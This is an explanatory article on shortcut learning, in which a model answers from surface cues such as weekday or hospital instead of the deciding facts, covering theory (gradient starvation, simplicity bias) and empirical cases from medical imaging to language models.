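# Shortcut learning in AI assistants that rely on surface cues such as job category or calendar day

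## What does it mean for an assistant to rely on a surface cue?

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a model trained on examples learns to answer from a superficial feature of the input instead of from the facts that make the answer right. This can happen when the feature usually goes with a certain answer, and people are unlikely to notice as long as the feature and the facts point to the same answer. Much of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort pictures or sentences into categories. The fault also matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which increasingly fit their advice to stored details about the user. The user's occupation and the calendar day now often reach an assistant along with the question, whether or not they are relevant.

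### Rules that work only on familiar data

Later surveys build on the account of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Its simplest demonstration trains a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted shape, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

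Besides position, counting white pixels was another unintended rule that would have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Tests on more pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules from classifying by shape, and nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended feature.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the data on which they work. Many rules fail on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on new ones, which statisticians call overfitting. A smaller set also works on new examples from the same source in the same proportions. Both shortcuts and the intended rule belong to this set, but shortcuts fail when the data differ systematically, while the intended rule still works. One example in their paper is a pneumonia detector that relied on a shortcut. It read chest X-rays well at a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly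 at new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

In the star pictures, position is a *cue*, a surface feature of the input that tends to occur with a certain answer. Shape is the *decisive variable*, the fact that determines which answer is right. The link between position and category is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that bases the answer on a cue when it should depend on the decisive variable. In a *conforming case*, such as a star at the top right, the cue and the decisive variable point to the same answer. In a *counterexample*, such as a star at the top left, they point to different answers. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) also distinguish correlations from shortcuts in *Navigating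 Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They treat the correlation as a property of the data, which becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

Researchers do not quite agree on how loose the link between a cue and the answer has to be for the cue to count as spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines a correlation as spurious only if the same attribute appears with more than one answer in the training data. Steinmann and colleagues object to a definition that depends on the strength of the link. The stars and moons example seems to support them, since position always matched category but was still a spurious cue. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do appear more often on water, while a photographer's signature that happens to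 appear only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. The link between weekdays and work exists in the world, so collecting data more carefully would not remove it.

Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on the task. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition, the usual one in statistics. About 44% of the papers objected to correlations that would not carry over to new data, 36% to ones irrelevant to the task, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones a human would not use, with some papers giving more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that the label reflects what a developer or user wants from the model. That is plausible, and it does not make the label arbitrary. For example, the day of the week determines whether tomorrow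 is a weekday, but it is only a cue when a user asks whether she is free tomorrow.

### What an assistant has to go on

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. In *post-training*, they train it further on example answers, have people or other models rate competing answers, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. They do not specify, for every kind of question, which fact should decide the answer. Training rewards a highly rated answer whatever rule produced it, and it tends to favour a surface cue when the cue is easier to learn than the deciding fact.

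When a user types a question, the model usually receives more than the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a test system to resemble how assistants handle personal information. It can add a *user profile* with ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, emotion and preferences. It can also add *memory*, meaning material from earlier conversations. Software first decides whether the question calls for memory and, if so, fetches the three stored passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's. This closeness measures similarity in topic, so a passage can be close to the question and still lack the fact that would answer it. Wang and colleagues wrote their test memories to match the question's topic without containing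 the answer.

A date can reach the model without the user or developer doing anything. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined chat templates, the code that comes with a model and arranges messages into its input. Templates for many recent open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, write a date, almost always today's, into hidden text that the model reads before the user's message. The addition can be as short as one line stating the current date, like the line *Dating the Model* (2026) puts before its test questions.

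The model receives the profession, the old conversation, the date and the question as text in one input. The format does not mark which parts are relevant to the answer. Wang and colleagues call it *irrelevant personalisation* when a model brings the user's details into an answer that does not depend on them.

### An invented example: the appointment

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant whether to book a two-hour appointment tomorrow morning. The answer depends on whether the user is on duty then. The user's roster is in the memory supplied with the question, so the assistant can look this up. It needs the date only to find the right line of the roster.

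Now suppose the assistant has learned a simpler rule, which is to advise against booking if tomorrow is a weekday and in favour if it is a weekend. Out of 1,000 such questions, 800 come from office workers and 200 from nurses. The rule gives the right advice to 784 of the office workers. The other 16 may have a Tuesday off or a Saturday shift. It is right for only 116 of the nurses, because they work in shifts. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a different assistant that reads the roster but makes a random error in one case out of ten.

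| Questions | Number | Right under the weekday rule | Accuracy of the weekday rule | Expected accuracy with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 800 | 784 | 98% | 90% |
| Nurses | 200 | 116 | 58% | 90% |
| All users | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Counterexamples only | 100 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

A developer who checked the weekday rule on another 1,000 questions from the same mix of users would again find it about 90% accurate, and might be satisfied. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, for a regression model, spurious correlations can improve performance on data like the training data. But the rule gets all 100 counterexamples wrong, 84 of which concern nurses, because a counterexample is a case where the weekday and the roster give different answers. An actual model would probably not follow the rule so strictly.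 It might use the weekday in most cases and the roster in some, and would then score above zero on the counterexamples.

This is why researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group of cases the model handles worst, alongside the average. With users grouped by occupation, the weekday rule has an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of 58%. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead group cases by each combination of cue and right answer. Here there are four such groups: weekday and on duty, weekday and free, weekend and on duty, and weekend and free. Two of them contain only counterexamples to the rule, so worst-group accuracy drops to 0%.

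Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on images they made by pasting photographed birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images, but 60.0% in its worst group. Later work uses the same two measures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports both and selects its training settings by worst-group accuracy.

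A weakness of worst-group accuracy is that someone has to choose the groups, and the measure exposes reliance on a cue only when the groups are related to that cue. If the developer in the appointment case had sorted the 1,000 users by the first letter of their surnames, every large group would probably have had an accuracy near 90%, and the shortcut would have stayed hidden.

Suppose the developer does look at occupation, sees the 58%, and trains the assistant on more questions from hospital nurses. The assistant may then learn that nurses work weekends. This will correct its advice to many nurses with Saturday shifts, and its average accuracy may well rise. But a nurse at a clinic that opens Monday to Friday might ask on a Friday about the next morning, when her roster shows she is free. She conforms to the weekday rule, which would have correctly told her to book, but she is a counterexample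 to the new rule, which tells her not to. The new rule also doesn't help a ward nurse who has a Wednesday free. It is better informed than "weekday no, weekend yes", but it is still a shortcut because the assistant relies on a job title when it should use the roster.

### Ignorance, random error and prejudice

An assistant that has learned a shortcut differs from one that lacks the fact it needs. If the roster is missing from the input, the assistant can ask for it, and going by the weekday in the meantime may even be reasonable. Supplying the roster fixes that problem. With a shortcut, the assistant has the roster but still bases its advice on the weekday. Geirhos and colleagues describe such failures as "neither a failure to learn nor a failure to generalise at all". The assistant has learned the wrong rule and applies it consistently to new cases.

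The last column of the table shows an assistant that makes occasional random errors. It has the same average as the weekday rule, but its mistakes fall on office workers and nurses alike, and knowing the day of the week would not help predict them. With the shortcut, we can predict which users will get bad advice.

For the same reason, a change in the answer when a cue changes does not by itself prove a shortcut. Zahran and colleagues altered only the date in front of questions that had nothing to do with dates. Individual answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches went both ways and largely cancelled out, which is a sign of unsteadiness rather than a shortcut. Mentioning a cue is even weaker evidence. If an assistant reads the roster, gives a nurse the right advice and adds a remark about hospital shifts, the remark may be tiresome, but it has not misled her. We can attribute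 wrong advice to a cue only if the errors go in the direction the cue suggests.

A shortcut need not involve prejudice, which ordinarily means an unfair attitude towards a group of people. The weekday rule contains no attitude and refers to no group. A model can also treat people unfairly without any shortcut, for example when the people who rated its training answers were unfair and it faithfully reproduces their judgements. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly link only some problems of unfair decision-making to shortcuts. One of their cases is a hiring tool that Amazon developed and trained on past human decisions. It favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Steinmann and colleagues add that people may reject a social bias for different reasons than they reject a background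 of water behind a bird, but that the technical difference is small, so remedies for one can work for the other.

The two can overlap in the appointment case as well. The weekday rule does not use occupation, yet it gives wrong advice to 42% of nurses and 2% of office workers. "Nurses work weekends" is closer to prejudice because it has the form of a stereotype. It attributes her profession's usual hours to the clinic nurse even though her own roster, in the same input, shows that she has Saturday off.

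## Why does training favour a cue over the fact that decides the answer?

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its average error on a set of examples. If every user in the training examples for the appointment question worked Monday to Friday, going by the weekday would give the same average error as looking up the roster, so a difference in error cannot be the reason a model learns one rule rather than the other.

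Training can favour a cue because the features that lower the error fastest gain weight first. Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce it. How fast a feature lowers the error depends on how easily the model can read it, how many examples contain it and how well it predicts the answer. The fact that decides the answer predicts it perfectly, but a cue may be easier to read, and that can be enough for the model to learn the cue first.

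### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show this. The right answer y is either +1 or −1. The decisive feature equals y in every case. The cue equals 3y in 90% of cases, which are the conforming cases, and −3y in the other 10%, which are the counterexamples. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two results, and answers with the sign of the total:

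score = w₁ × decisive feature + w₂ × cue

Multiplying the score by y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The margin is w₁ + 3w₂ on conforming cases and w₁ − 3w₂ on counterexamples. A model with a positive w₁ and no weight on the cue would get everything right.

The error on each case is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Each case therefore pulls on a weight in proportion to the feature's value, times y, times the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. If both weights start at zero, that probability is one half everywhere, and the average pulls are:

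pull on w₁ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

pull on w₂ = 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2

After a step of size 0.1, w₁ is 0.05 and w₂ is 0.12. The margin is 0.05 + 0.36 = 0.41 on conforming cases and 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31 on counterexamples. The model now answers 90% of cases correctly but gets every counterexample wrong, even though one of its two inputs is the correct answer.

The next table repeats this first step with different cues. The decisive feature is the same in every row, and the pull on it is always 0.5.

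| Size of the cue | Cases that contain the cue | How often it agrees with the answer | Pull on the cue's weight | Margin on counterexamples after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all | 90% | 1.2 | −0.31 |
| 3 | all | 100% in training | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| 3 | all | 60% | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| 3 | one in ten | 90% | 0.12 | +0.01 |
| 1 | all | 90% | 0.4 | +0.01 |

A feature's size here represents how easy it is for the model to read, because even a small weight on a large feature changes the score a lot. When the cue is no larger than the decisive feature, the model correctly answers the counterexamples, where the cue and the answer disagree, from the first step. If the cue is three times as large, the model gets all of them wrong once the cue agrees with the answer in more than five out of nine cases. A rare cue does much less damage, since most examples don't change its weight.

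### What longer training changes

If the training data contain no counterexamples, longer training does not help. Every case then changes the cue's weight three times as much as the decisive weight, w₁, so the cue's weight stays three times as large. The margin on a counterexample is w₁ − 9w₁, or −8w₁, which becomes more negative as the weights grow, so the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers to counterexamples.

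The outcome is different when some training examples contradict the cue. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. In the worked example, that boundary ignores the cue, because any weight on the cue narrows the gap on one group of cases. But the approach is very slow, since the distance from that boundary shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps.

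Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the same two-feature set-up with a cue of any size. They showed that the cue's influence relative to the decisive feature also fades as 1/log t, and more slowly when counterexamples are rarer. The first training steps build the correlation into the weights, while all cases still affect the updates equally. By the time the counterexamples dominate the updates, the error and the steps are small, so the correlation is slow to undo.

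In the worked example, the margin on counterexamples falls for about 16 steps, to roughly −1.28, and becomes positive only after about 100. If only one case in a hundred is a counterexample, the margin takes well over a thousand steps to become positive. The cue's weight settles near 0.37 and never returns to zero, but the decisive weight keeps growing and eventually outweighs it.

A shortcut can survive because counterexamples are rare, because training stops early, or because the fact that decides the answer is hard to read. These conditions also reinforce one another. For instance, a developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off will stop sooner if counterexamples are too rare to affect the average much.

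Long training works better in this example than on real pictures, because the example's decisive feature is a single clean number. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights when it has to separate more pictures by their actual content, probably because a larger collection includes more unusual pictures. It can use smaller weights if it sorts the majority that fit the cue by the cue, and uses the content only for the few counterexamples. The boundary with the widest gap therefore relies partly on the cue, and even endless training would not remove that reliance. The researchers demonstrated this with handwritten digits and an added two-valued feature that stood in for background colour. The more closely this feature matched the answer in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy when they reversed the link in testing.

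They also tested whether repetition alone matters. They took a set of pictures in which the cue was right as often as it was wrong, and copied the pictures where it was right until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, although the copying added no new pictures. This is good evidence that the early pull towards frequent cases affects neural networks as well as logistic regression.

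### Ease of reading against predictive value

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues at Google (2023) experimentally separated a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The potential shortcut was never more predictive than the core feature, but they could make it more available by scaling it up.

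Neither feature was perfectly predictive, so even an ideal classifier would have used both. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut, and counted only reliance beyond that as bias. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, networks favoured it even though it was less predictive.

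The bias also depended on the kind of model. Linear models showed little of it, adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave the same contrast between linear and nonlinear models. This fits the worked example, whose linear model stops relying on the shortcut if training lasts long enough. The early advantage of an available feature seems to last longer in nonlinear networks, and modern language models are nonlinear and deep.

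A cue can be more available simply because it is larger. In another experiment by Hermann and colleagues, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A standard image network, ResNet-18, favoured the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. They suggest that this may help explain why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

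### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to read because its relation to the answer is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of a feature. If all high values belong to one class and all low values to the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature, the boundary needs six pieces. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Earlier researchers mostly saw it as an advantage, since it could explain why large networks do not simply memorise their training data.

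Shah and colleagues showed how extreme the bias can be. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four kinds of image network learned to classify these pictures perfectly, and all relied on the digit alone. Randomly swapping the photographs had no effect on their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were also learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

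In that experiment the digit was always right, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on familiar data. A further test used artificial data in which a simple feature was only 95% predictive, while several complex seven-band features were each 100% predictive. Networks trained on only the complex features learned them and scored 100%. Adding the simple feature made networks rely on it exclusively and lowered their score on new data to about 95%, even after a search over training settings.

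The same networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training data, higher than the simple feature alone allows. They had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the features that explained them. If so, a few counterexamples in the training data may not teach the right rule, because a large enough model can memorise them individually.

Simplicity in this sense is a property of artificial data with known features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, write that this research relies on partly artificial datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious features in real data are the simple ones. Their hypothesis is plausible when the cue is a weekday and the deciding fact is in a roster, because one line of text gives the weekday, while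 using the roster means finding the right date and comparing hours.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a model comes to rely on, and gradient starvation offers a possible explanation for why the other feature stays unlearned. Once a model classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes almost no gradient to any weight. If the model can already classify most examples this way using the cue, little gradient is left for learning the fact that decides the answer.

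In the version of the worked example without counterexamples, the cue's weight is 1.5 and the margin is 5 by the time the decisive weight reaches 0.5. The model then gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.7%, so the pull on the decisive weight is 0.007. Without the cue, the pull at the same decisive weight would be 0.38, more than fifty times as much.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which studies a class where every example contains one feature and only some contain a second. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. They give each feature a *strength*, which increases with the size of the feature and the number of examples that contain it. They prove that when training couples two features, increasing the strength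 of the stronger one reduces the trained model's final response to the weaker one.

The proof treats the network as a linear function of its weights, which is a reasonable approximation only for extremely wide networks. But Pezeshki and colleagues also found the effect in an ordinary small network. They trained it to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimisation method and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

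Hermann and colleagues object that feature strength, a single number for predicting which feature a model will use, mixes predictivity with availability. The two need different remedies. Adding counterexamples lowers a cue's predictivity but not its availability, because the model can still read the cue just as easily.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation is not always harmful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, ignoring the weaker features can protect a model from overfitting. A model that learned every feature with some predictive value would also learn many that predict only by chance.

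### A proof for a network that learns its own features

Much of this theory concerns linear models, or networks simplified until they behave like linear models. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small nonlinear network throughout training in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates each step from a random batch of examples.

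Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two numbers differ (exclusive or, XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the answer, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which equals the answer except in a fraction λ of cases, called counterexamples. The remaining numbers are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of units that output zero for negative inputs, and every training batch consists of new examples.

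Training goes through several phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the cue takes the sign that makes the unit useful for predicting the answer.
- The weight on the cue then grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a similar percentage rate but starts far behind, since the fixed part of its growth is smaller by a factor of about the square root of d. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the cue.
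- For the rest of training, the cue's growth slows because the network already classifies the conforming cases confidently. The same confidence suppresses the XOR feature, whose growth rate falls exponentially as the margins increase.

According to the theorem, with high probability, accuracy then approaches 100% on conforming cases and 0% on counterexamples as d increases. This takes about as much training data as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a cue. The network could therefore learn the right rule from that much data, but the cue prevents it.

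The result holds only under strict conditions. The most important is that counterexamples become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this condition only for the last phase, so their proof of the cue's rapid early growth also covers a fixed share of counterexamples. For what happens later in that case, they rely on simulations and a simplified calculation.

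The simulated network had ten hidden units and took inputs of 100 numbers. When counterexamples were common enough, the cue's weight grew, overshot and shrank again, and several units learned the XOR feature around step 500. A separate group of units still represented the cue after the network had learned XOR. Similarly, the cue's weight stays above zero in logistic regression.

The simplified calculation follows a single unit and gives a rate at which the XOR feature grows once the cue has levelled off:

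growth rate = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

The right rule is learned at a rate of about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples and about 0.09 with 1%, so making counterexamples ten times rarer slows learning more than fourfold. The calculation leaves out the interactions between units, so it supports the simulations but is not a proof.

### From small networks to language models

LaBonte and Muthukumar also note that their proof covers only two-layer networks and two-valued data with one decisive feature and one cue, while real data may contain many of each. They warn against treating guarantees from simplified settings as statements about real systems. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still lack a single formal definition of a shortcut feature. This makes it difficult even to state a comparable theorem about a language model,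 in which no single input number represents "weekday" or "on duty".

The networks in these proofs also begin with weights that are zero, near zero or random, so they have to learn to read every feature from scratch, whereas post-training begins with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks given two equally predictive features typically favoured the one that was easier to extract before training began. If the same is true of language models, earlier training largely determines which features are available during post-training. For a model that already reads timetables well, a roster might be about as easy to use as a weekday, and the cue would then lose much of its advantage.

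Greater model size could strengthen or weaken the bias towards easy cues. Depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' small networks, but a larger language model may also be better at reading complicated facts, which would narrow the gap in availability. The theory does not determine which effect is stronger, but it gives good reason to expect a shortcut when a cue is easy to read, the deciding fact is hard to read and counterexamples are rare. Finding out whether a particular assistant has learned a shortcut requires testing that assistant.

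## What happens when the cue points the wrong way?

A direct way to test a model for a shortcut is to break the link between the cue and the right answer and see whether accuracy falls. Researchers first did this with medical classifiers trained on ordinary hospital records, and later with language models. Newer models do better on several of these tests, but they still make mistakes when the cue is misleading.

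### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the hospital-recognising detector that Geirhos and colleagues use as an example. They trained image networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The correct diagnosis depended on the state of the lungs, but the hospital was a strong cue because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones.

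The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

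In the mixed test, most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient came from different hospitals, so recognising the hospital was often enough to rank them correctly, which raised the AUC to 0.931. The hospital cannot help to rank patients who all come from the same one, so the AUC was lower within Mount Sinai (0.805) and within NIH (0.733). The drop in Indiana therefore does not mean that the network was worse at reading lungs there.

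In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues varied only the cue. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but divided the cases between the hospitals differently in each set. They then trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
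| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the hospital was useless as a cue, and the network did about equally well in both tests. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at the familiar hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same whichever hospital had the higher rate.

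Removing the metal token that identified the hospital would probably not have helped much. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, and most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source. Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem either, because a network could distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

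In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) varied the test patients instead of the hospital. Their network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. It could also have used cues about the patient, such as age or a recent fall, and about hospital routine, such as which scanner took the picture and whether the order had priority. To separate these cues from the fracture itself, they chose comparison patients without fractures who resembled the fracture patients in more and more respects.

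Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). Matching on all the patient facts lowered it to 0.67, and matching on hospital routine as well lowered it to 0.52, about as good as guessing. Facts about hospital routine predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without the X-ray, and a network could identify the scanner from the X-ray almost perfectly.

A shortcut was avoidable on this task. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with an earlier fracture detector by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. Badgeley and colleagues' own network used images of only 299 by 299 pixels. Zech and colleagues warn that shrinking X-rays this much can remove important details and so make a network rely more on other features. If that happened here, it fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on whichever feature is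 more available.

### The day and hour of a blood test

The closest early case of a calendar cue comes from hospital laboratories. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, analysed the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to compare how well the results and the timing of 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted survival three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

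The main example is the white blood cell count, since an abnormal count can indicate infection or cancer. Three-year survival was 87.8% for patients with a normal count on a Sunday, and about the same for patients with an abnormally low (87.4%) or abnormally high (88.8%) count on a Wednesday. The hour made a larger difference. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm.

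The cue worked because doctors rarely order this test at night or on a weekend unless they think the patient is sick. The timing therefore reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on observations that nobody entered in the record. Early-morning tests also come more often from patients already admitted to the hospital, but this explained only part of the link.

Timing was often the better predictor for the other tests too. The result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 kinds of test, and timing did better than the result for 118 of them (68%). The best single predictor was most often the time since the previous test, followed by the result and then the hour of the day, so the day of the week was not the main reason timing did well.

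The cue works only as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way, because a Sunday test does not itself make anyone ill. Similarly, the weekday rule in the appointment example works only for people with office hours. Suppose a hospital began to test every inpatient on Sundays. A normal Sunday count would no longer be a bad sign, but a model trained on the old records would still treat it as one. Moving a patient's test from Sunday to Wednesday would make the model's prediction more favorable without improving the patient's health. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such timing might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that it would need updating as practice changed. They did not test a model elsewhere, so they did not measure how much its performance would drop.

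### Single words in an argument

In text, a cue can be as small as one word. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test in which a model has to complete an argument. For example, the argument might be that it is raining, so you should take an umbrella. The model chooses between two unstated assumptions, "it is bad to get wet" and "it is good to get wet", and only the first supports the conclusion. BERT, a language model from 2018, got 77% right in its best run, while people without training averaged about 80%.

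The decisive variable is whether the assumption supports the conclusion, but the assumptions also contained words that went with the right choice. Niven and Kao measure the usefulness of such a word with three quantities:

applicability = number of questions in which the word occurs in one of the two options but not the other

productivity = share of those questions in which the option with the word is right

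coverage = applicability ÷ total number of questions

With two options, a word is useful as a cue if its productivity is above 50%. The strongest cue was "not", with 61% productivity and 64% coverage. A model that chose the option with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would be right in 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of cases. This is far below BERT's 77%, and "not" was even less productive in the test questions. If BERT was relying on cues, it must have combined many of them. Other productive cues included "is", "do", "will not" and "cannot".

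Niven and Kao tested how well BERT could do from cues alone by training it on the two options without the argument. No one can do the task properly without the argument, yet the best run still reached 71%. They attribute the other six points of BERT's best score with the full argument to cues in the rest of the argument, because adding one part of it raised the best score by four points and adding the other part raised it by two. This attribution is less convincing because it compares only the best of 20 runs, and the typical run got worse with either addition.

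Their final, much stronger test added a copy of every question with the opposite conclusion, so that the other option became the right one. Every word in the options then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, which made its productivity exactly 50%. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its median score to 50%.

BERT relied less on "not" than the simpler models in the same study. It had learned when to ignore that word and use other cues. A more capable model may therefore pass a test for one obvious cue because it uses less obvious ones.

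### One habit inferred from another

Larger language models also make this kind of mistake when they read medical notes. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how models extract patients' social circumstances, such as employment, living conditions and substance use. The models had to classify a patient's drug use as current, past or none/unknown. The correct answer depends on what the note reports about drugs, and the surface cue is a mention of alcohol or smoking.

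Mentions of alcohol or smoking led models to report current or past drug use where there was none. Sakib and colleagues removed these mentions in controlled experiments to examine whether they caused the errors. The models also performed differently for male and female patients. A medical record should contain what the patient reported, even though people who smoke may well be more likely to use drugs. An assistant makes a similar mistake when it assumes that someone works weekends because they are a nurse.

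*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reported an earlier measurement on more general language tasks. It introduced Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests, most of which require a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper found shortcut learning in large language models, even when the prompt included a few worked examples. It suggested that step-by-step reasoning might work better than examples, which later tests allow us to check.

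### Exam questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason through medical exam questions or recognise familiar patterns. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert reviewed the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was the only right answer in 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The surface cue here is that an option looks familiar given the symptoms, but the right answer depends on whether that option is medically correct.

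All six models lost accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 16% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports drops of more than 25% for GPT-4o, about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 40% for Llama 3.3-70B.

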